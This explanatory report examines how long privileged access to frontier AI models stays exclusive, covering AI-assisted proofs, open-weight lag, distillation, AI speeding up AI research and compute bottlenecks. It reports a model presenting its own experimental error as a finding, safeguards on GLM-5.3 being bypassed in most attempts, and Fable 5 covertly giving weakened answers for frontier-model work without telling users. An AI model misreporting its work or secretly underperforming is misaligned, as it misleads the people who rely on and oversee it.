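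People without those models had been working on the same problem. In August, four researchers at Stanford proved a special case of what the conjecture predicts about quantum computers. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that mathematicians would very likely have proved it themselves with some more years. If so, PSI got the result years earlier than mathematicians would have without AI.

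Neither proof shows how much of the credit belongs to the unreleased model, though the results make it look like an enormous advantage. Alpöge is an expert who guided Claude over months of repeated attempts, according to a Quanta Magazine article by Konstantin Kakaes that is summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Few people could have done that with any model. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but produced a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. Alpöge was one of the mathematicians who examined that result. A better model is only one possible reason the company went from failure to success in about three months. The company also had more time and more attempts, and could learn from what went wrong.

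PSI's case has the same problem, because Aaronson does not know how much the start-up's research system contributed compared with the model. To test this properly, researchers would run that system for three days with the best public model, and then run the unreleased model without the system. They would also have to repeat this on many problems, including unsolved ones, because companies announce their successes and have little reason to publish their failures.

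Privileged access to a model is not always enough. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Kakaes. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was not among them, which surprised Aaronson because he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If it had, then PSI succeeded because of its system, its persistence or luck. Both proofs show that people with unreleased models have had an opportunity that others did not, but not how much better those people would do on an average problem.

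The leading companies may also have much less of an edge over each other than over everyone else. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and mathematicians had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own, slightly weaker result later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The few hours between the announcements may not be the real gap, since OpenAI may have hurried out a proof it already had, but neither company could have kept the discovery to itself for long.

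### Who benefits from a published proof

Once a proof is public, everyone can use it, so it is an absolute gain, like a patch for a software flaw found by an approved defender. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein downloaded Alpöge's code and, by the day after its release, had used the University of Waterloo's servers to check all 175,187 files. A day later he had a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini (Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). PSI published its paper and code, and the researchers who had proved the special case wrote an explanation of the full proof for other experts.

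But people can have access to a proof without understanding it. Rubinstein's guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright, so much of the argument still exists only in Lean. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians with the strongest models may be able to use such a proof sooner than others, which would give them a second advantage after the result was public.

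Credit is a relative gain, because it goes to whoever is first. Before the Riemann proof, Alpöge had spent almost a year working with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, on a problem about the Euler equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians saw this work as a step towards the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a $1 million prize. According to Willison, the two used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI then announced that an unreleased model had resolved Navier–Stokes.

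Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, Scientific American reports. Both accounts are plausible. But if a company with a much stronger model can finish a problem in days, even a rumour about which approach works could let it overtake people who have spent a year on the problem. Researchers who know this have a reason to keep their ideas to themselves.

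Other people lose their research topics. Aaronson writes that some graduate students had organised their entire research around proving his conjecture. Like everyone else, they now know it is true, but they no longer have a thesis topic.

### Ordinary office work

Famous open problems are a poor guide to most jobs. In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

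The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this is still a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information into it.

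Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. For this kind of work, choosing the right public model could therefore matter more than getting the next one a few weeks early.

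These tests measured models working alone, so they probably understate what a model adds to a capable person. An Epoch researcher would likely have spotted the faulty limit in a few minutes and rerun the experiment, while someone without that experience might have published the finding. The same model is more useful to the researcher. A stronger model could widen that difference by giving experts more to work with, or narrow it by making fewer mistakes that need an expert to catch. Mathematicians had an advantage here because Lean checked the Riemann proof for them. Epoch tested models that anyone can buy, and unreleased ones may do better.

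Even a small improvement in a model can make a sudden difference to its user. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An organisation with a slightly worse model still has to pay somebody to check and correct each chart. Epoch's cheaper charts don't harm its readers, but a competing research group with the worse model loses out if both are applying for the same grant.

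## How long does exclusive access stay exclusive?

Exclusive access to a given level of AI ability has recently lasted between two weeks and about seven months. It ends when outsiders can get an equally good model from any source. The developer fully controls when it releases its own model more widely, but not when a rival catches up, someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, or imitators train a model on its model's answers.

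### Later releases and rival companies

Many early users get only a short lead. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public 13 days later, according to Mantell and Stewart. The public waited nine weeks for a model like Mythos Preview, from the start of Project Glasswing to the launch of Fable 5, though people who write exploits waited longer because of Fable's filters.

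Rivals can release comparable models nearly as quickly, and they don't need the leader's consent. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and about six weeks later the public had Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap was even shorter in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview scored 165 on a version of the index that uses only security tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 162. But a rival's model helps outsiders only if they can use it, and OpenAI and Google also restrict some of their security models to approved customers.

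### Open-weight models

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so companies and governments find this route the hardest to close. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then counted the days between the two releases.

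On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closer to the strongest models than measuring it a month later.

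In cybersecurity the lag is longer. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160 on Epoch's security index. That score is between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April, so Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch also measured the lag as of October, but Z.ai had published the weights in late August, when the lag was roughly five months.

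The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models trail closed ones by comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they suggest that open models are further behind on long tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

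Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also measures the lag on Epoch's general index and on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures it with METR's time horizons.

| Source | What the models did | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
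| Mozilla, September 2026 | Tasks of increasing length | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short security tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Security tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |

Mozilla also estimated that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because METR's recent estimates of the doubling time for frontier models are much shorter than 5.5 months, which leaves little or no difference in pace between open and closed models.

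The real lag could be longer than most of these figures, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Epoch's trial of office tasks also suggests a longer lag. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with that.

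None of these measurements covers models that a company keeps to itself, so outsiders don't know how far ahead those models are. Raschka uses only public models and points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch's security index includes Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, but it can't include secret models. If insiders are up to three months ahead of the public, they are up to about six months ahead of someone using the best open-weight model.

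### How long the Mythos lead lasted

Mythos Preview is the best case for checking these estimates because Anthropic restricted it specifically to give defenders a head start. The American testing center CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. It was therefore premature for Tom Uren to argue in June 2026 that open-weight progress had already made the debate over Mythos moot (Uren 2026, in a newsletter on Lawfare).

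GLM-5.3 came much closer. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accept that models comparable to Mythos Preview have arrived. They used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous, but AISI also found that the safeguards on earlier open models were barely an obstacle.

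The head start therefore lasted a little under five months, from 7 April to late August. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Defenders needed much longer than five months, since even by November open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

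### Learning from another model's answers

Imitators can also shorten a lead through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers serve as examples of good work, so the imitators can skip much of the trial and error that the original developer paid for.

In June 2026 Anthropic told senior members of the Senate Banking Committee that operators connected to Alibaba had done this to Claude. It alleged 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 44 days. That averages 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might have, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

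Distillation works only on a model that imitators can query. It can therefore bring them close to the best public model, but a model that never leaves the company is out of reach unless an insider leaks its answers. Distillation probably also explains only part of the progress of Chinese models. The newsletter Interconnects attributes Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to good execution on data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that Chinese labs can concentrate on the most valuable uses, while the American leaders have to serve very large businesses with many different needs. Z.ai's flagship models, for example, have not been able to process images.

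No public measurement separates the effect of distillation from other factors that help open models keep up. If American companies managed to stop distillation completely, open models might fall further behind by a few weeks or by many months.

### Having a model and using it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies spread slowly even after they work. Once a better method exists, someone has to build useful products with it, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around electricity, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite survey evidence from 2024 that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5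 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

Slow adoption can waste a short lead. Suppose a hospital gets a model three months before everyone else. It has to review the security risks, agree a contract, connect the model to patient records and train staff to notice its mistakes. If this takes a year, the public will have had the model for nine months before the hospital gets much out of it.

But another hospital that starts on the day of public release has to do the same work. If it also needs a year, it finishes three months after the first. Slow adoption delays the benefit of early access but doesn't necessarily shrink the lead, unless the second hospital can learn from the first one's mistakes.

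Staff at AI companies have much less of this work to do. They can try a new model on their own code as soon as it runs, and they know its faults because they trained it. Slow adoption therefore protects outsiders from the hospitals and banks with early access, but does little to protect them from the developers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption is already fast by historical standards, since professionals such as doctors had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. In a joint article in the magazine Asterisk later that year, the two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became extremely general and capable, but disagreed about how soon that would happen.

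Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Businesses can switch to open models quickly when the work is simple and the saving is large. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that open-weight use had surged in a single quarter because the flagship models were too expensive. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. These are easy cases, because a company that already uses one model through an API can replace it without reorganising anything.

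Computing power is less of an obstacle than it first appears. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. But its users can rent a machine or pay a hosting company by the token, though skill and private data are harder to rent. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

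Attackers also seem to have been slow to use GLM-5.3. More than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, whom Blanco cites. This is weak evidence, since victims rarely know which model an attacker used. In a controlled test, Epoch got GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. An attacker who can do that needs much less preparation than a hospital needs to defend itself.

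### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's launch also set off a political argument. In July 2026, Microsoft organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter warned that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. It also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

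Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said he had never advocated a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In its own statement, Anthropic asked for three other measures: keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian countries, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models for safety, whether open or closed. Amodei was especially worried about biology, where a model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus that takes years to defend against.

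OpenAI has been on both sides of the debate over open models. Before it signed the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described it and Anthropic as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with security skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Critics such as David Sacks call this kind of warning a route to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Nvidia, on the other side, also has an interest, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

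In an August exchange with Amodei, the investor Gavin Baker argued that there were only two responses to dangerous AI, either concentrating it in a few companies and politicians or spreading it as widely as possible. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, he preferred to spread it because he thought trusting absolute power to be benevolent had rarely ended well.

Amodei called this a false choice. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers train them with more computing power and data. Open weights help somewhat, he said, but "they simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". A company with a million chips can run far more copies of a free model than a university can, and can also train the next one. Fortune (2026) reports that he did not mean only one or a few companies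 would survive.

Weights can be widely available even if a few companies own most of the chips, so Baker's appeal to history doesn't really answer this. But owning chips gives a company less control than owning both the chips and the only copy of the model. No other company can supply Claude if Anthropic refuses a customer access, whereas another hosting company can run Kimi if one refuses. According to Noqta, the security researcher Niels Provos similarly argued in June that no government order can revoke an open-weight model. His example was the overnight loss of Fable 5.

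The record so far also suggests that more chips do not guarantee a long lead. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Yet in December the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the best public American one.

Amodei's argument still holds where the number of copies decides who wins. A trading firm with ten thousand agents can beat one with ten, even if they all run on the same free model. But for someone who needs one good assistant for a tax return or a security check, having a model that nobody can withhold matters much more than running many copies. Open weights therefore limit a company's power to choose its users but do little to stop it from outspending them.

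### What would make a lead last longer

If a company withholds its best model, outsiders can't get it through a later release, and imitators can't query it to copy it. Rivals and open-weight developers can still reach the same level independently, but it would be harder for outsiders to tell how far behind they are. If every leading company did this, the published lag of open-weight models would shrink because the public models they are compared with would stop improving, though the real gap could be growing.

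Restrictions on open weights could also have a large effect, especially in the United States. In early December, an American organisation that lost access to Chinese models and had to rely on Ergo would have gone from 93 days behind the public frontier to 177. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. Developers can also restrict their own weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai nevertheless presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos, arguing that small security teams should have such tools too. A two-week delay hardly changes a five-month lead, but a developer with a more dangerous model might wait much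 longer.

A chip shortage would slow several routes to wider access. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so export controls that keep chips out of China also delay models that people elsewhere download. Closed companies might also benefit from having more chips and more customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which open-weight developers cannot easily collect from people who run the models on their own machines.

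## Does an early lead grow by itself?

An early lead can grow by itself if the people with the strongest models use them to build stronger ones faster than others can catch up. AI already speeds up AI research a good deal, at least at Anthropic. There is much less evidence that this is widening any company's lead over its rivals, and hardly any that a bank or start-up with early access gains a lead that keeps growing.

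### Engelbart's strategy

Douglas Engelbart hoped for this kind of growth in 1962. In his report on augmenting human intellect, he proposed equipping computer programmers first. They would write the software for any augmentation system, so whatever helped them would also speed up work on the next version. He wanted the researchers to use their own results in their daily work, a strategy he later called bootstrapping.

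Engelbart's lab at the Stanford Research Institute followed this plan. The staff wrote their programs and reports on the system they were building, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and shared editing on a screen. The small team was many years ahead of ordinary computer users, but it did not stay ahead. Several members moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s and took their knowledge with them. By the time other companies sold the mouse to the public, Engelbart's lab had lost its funding.

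AI companies now do much the same thing with more powerful tools. A model that is good at programming goes first to the engineers and researchers who are training its successor. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company had not reached this point but that it could happen sooner than most institutions expect.

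### A model of growth and catch-up

A small model helps to show when a lead grows. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

If the public gets every model three months after insiders do, and everyone's AI doubles in ability each year, insiders' AI is always 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as able as the public's. Their relative lead neither shrinks nor grows.

Now suppose that insiders also improve faster. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of insiders' ability divided by outsiders' ability, so that *x* is 0 when the two are equal and 0.69 when insiders are twice as able. Insiders' faster growth adds *d* to this gap each year. Outsiders reduce it by copying, and they reduce it more when there is more to copy, at a rate of *c* times the gap per year:

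d*x*/d*t* = *d* − *cx*

The gap stops changing when the two effects cancel out, at *x* = *d*/*c*.

With *d* = 0.5, insiders would gain about 65 per cent a year on outsiders if nobody copied them. If *c* is 2, copying alone would halve any gap in about four months, and the gap settles at 0.25, which makes insiders 1.28 times as able as outsiders. If *c* is only 0.5, copying alone would take nearly 17 months to halve a gap, and insiders end up 2.7 times as able. In both cases, insiders' permanent advantage in growth gives them only a limited lead.

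The result can be very different if *d* rises with the lead, as it would if a better model sped up its owner's research. Suppose insiders' extra growth is 0.5 + *kx*, where *k* measures how strongly the lead feeds back into research. The gap then settles at 0.5/(*c* − *k*) only if *k* is smaller than *c*. The table keeps *c* at 2 and starts with both sides equal.

| Feedback (*k*) | How far ahead insiders get |
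|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 1.28 times |
| 1 | Settles at 1.65 times |
| 1.5 | Settles at 2.7 times |
| 2.5 | Never settles: 1.9 times after one year, 5.6 after two, more than 30 after three |

A lead compounds when it grows by itself. Stronger feedback can cause this, but so can slower copying. A company that stops releasing its best models makes them harder to copy, so its lead might start to compound even if its research goes no faster than before.

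Catch-up with released models has been fairly quick so far. In December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind. Nobody outside the companies can measure how quickly others catch up with models that stay secret. The feedback is easier to study because AI companies have started publishing figures on how much their own models help them.

### Faster work

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, whose typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Favaro and Clark said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

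In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, which it had not yet announced. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and instead having every technical employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. The post considers this very unlikely.

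People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), workers reported that AI multiplied their speed by a median of three but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The experiment took place in early 2025, with weaker models and less experienced users, so it is stronger evidence that self-reports are unreliable than that AI doesn't help now.

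Anthropic's tests give more direct evidence for tasks with a fixed goal. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend a lot on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect a real training run to become 52 times faster.

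Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, without showing them what happened later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This kind of judgement is hard to train. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but less well when success is slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction.

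### Why output is not progress

Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the work in a research project eight times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 47.5, with 40 hours for the unchanged work and 7.5 for the work AI speeds up. The whole project goes 2.1 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster.

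Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Staff also come up with many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If they did, Anthropic's engineers would be finishing about twice as many projects as before and merging about twice as much code. They are merging eight times as much, so a lot of it must be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of it is very useful. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Other extra code is probably less useful, like a chart that someone makes only because it now takes five minutes.

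Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model that lets the mix of work change. In this model, if people spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, and their code output rises by a factor of *M*, total output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. If they spent half their time coding, an eightfold rise in code output raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The result barely changes under different assumptions about how well code can substitute for other research work. It depends more on the quality of the code. Kwa's central guess of about 2.5 times falls to about 2 if AI uses nearly twice as many lines as a person for the same job. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

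Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of AI research depends on labour raised to the power of 0.55 and computing power raised to the power of 0.45. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much with the same computing power, research goes about 1.8 times faster, so writing eight times as much code may not even double the speed of research.

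### METR's estimate of progress

To measure Anthropic's progress, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

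Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

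AI is not the only possible cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024, which suggests that a new training method can raise everyone's speed without AI doing any of the research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025 but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster.

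This large effect surprised well-informed people. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But METR's 80 per cent figure is a guess, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking how METR arrived at it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the details could speed up other labs. If he is right, withholding them also helps to preserve Anthropic's lead.

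The public also learns about acceleration late. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

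### Acceleration and the gap between companies

If AI makes Anthropic's research 1.7 times faster, Anthropic does not necessarily gain on its rivals, because they use AI too. Its lead depends on how much more its internal model helps than the best model a rival can use.

In one calculation by Lifland and colleagues, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the factor would have been about 1.45 in August, halfway between. By this rough estimate, a rival with tools three months behind Anthropic's would have progressed at 1.45 times the old rate in November, while Anthropic progressed at 1.7 times, about 17 per cent faster.

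In the model of growth and catch-up, if the rival's time horizons double every 3.6 months, its growth rate is about 2.3 a year, and 17 per cent of that gives a *d* of about 0.4. With fairly quick copying (*c* = 2), the company with the better tools would end up about 1.2 times as able as its rival. This calculation rests on several guesses, but it shows how a large speed-up can produce only a modest lead when everyone has similar tools.

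OpenAI also has strong internal models, so it may not be three months behind. When METR included models from all developers, it got an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Anthropic may really have sped up more than the others. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which would be surprising if either company had been pulling ahead for a year. One may still be further ahead with models it has not released.

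Organizations that cannot train frontier models are in a worse position. A university lab or a small start-up can use the public model to do AI research faster, but it has no large training run in which to use the results.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The main reason to doubt that AI research will keep accelerating is that experiments need chips. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. If AI helps them prepare experiments ten times faster but the company has the same number of chips, most of the experiments will wait longer in the queue.

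On the strongest version of this view, the scarcer input determines the speed of progress, so faster research labour makes little difference unless the supply of computing power also grows faster. METR's findings fit this version poorly, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, first wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that this ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he revised this to say only that it counted against the most extreme view.

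The weaker claim is probably right. Davidson has always found it more plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace. A company that has only doubled its speed would not have reached such a limit yet. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs, however capable their AI assistants are. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

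Limited computing power already seems to slow AI progress considerably. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for AI to progress twice as fast. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to provide half of it, and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase ninefold (three squared).

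Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives a range of four to nine. She adds that researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the figure may now be about ten. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, only a 3.5-fold rise in labour is needed to double the speed of research. Unlike Cotra, Greenblatt does not treat the growth of training runs as a separate source of progress.

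If Cotra is right, only a small part of each gain in a company's labour turns into faster progress. Gains can still compound, because the models keep improving and computing power keeps growing, by Kwa's estimate about threefold a year. Davidson describes the loop in three steps: a better model provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Progress keeps accelerating without extra computing power only if not too much is lost across these steps. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe and the second only slightly stronger, and that progress still might or might not keep accelerating without extra computing power.

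Lifland and his co-authors are more confident. They all expect that some company will probably have AI in 2027 that could replace all of its human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. Anthropic's rule that a new frontier model must wait 14 days before it helps improve the next one is a small step toward slowing down.

A bottleneck in computing power would not make access more equal either. If progress is limited by how many experiments a company can run, the companies with the most chips will get the most out of any model, and a rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips will still fall behind. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. Opening up the models would help outsiders with many things, but it would not let them do AI research as fast as the AI companies.

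### Hidden limits in Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to stop other AI developers from getting the full benefit of its model. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document about their abilities and risks, described new measures that would make Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models. The passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), covers work such as pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design.

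This restriction was hidden, whereas Fable's filters for cybersecurity and biology notify the user. Someone who asked for help with a pretraining pipeline could get a deliberately weakened answer with no warning (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

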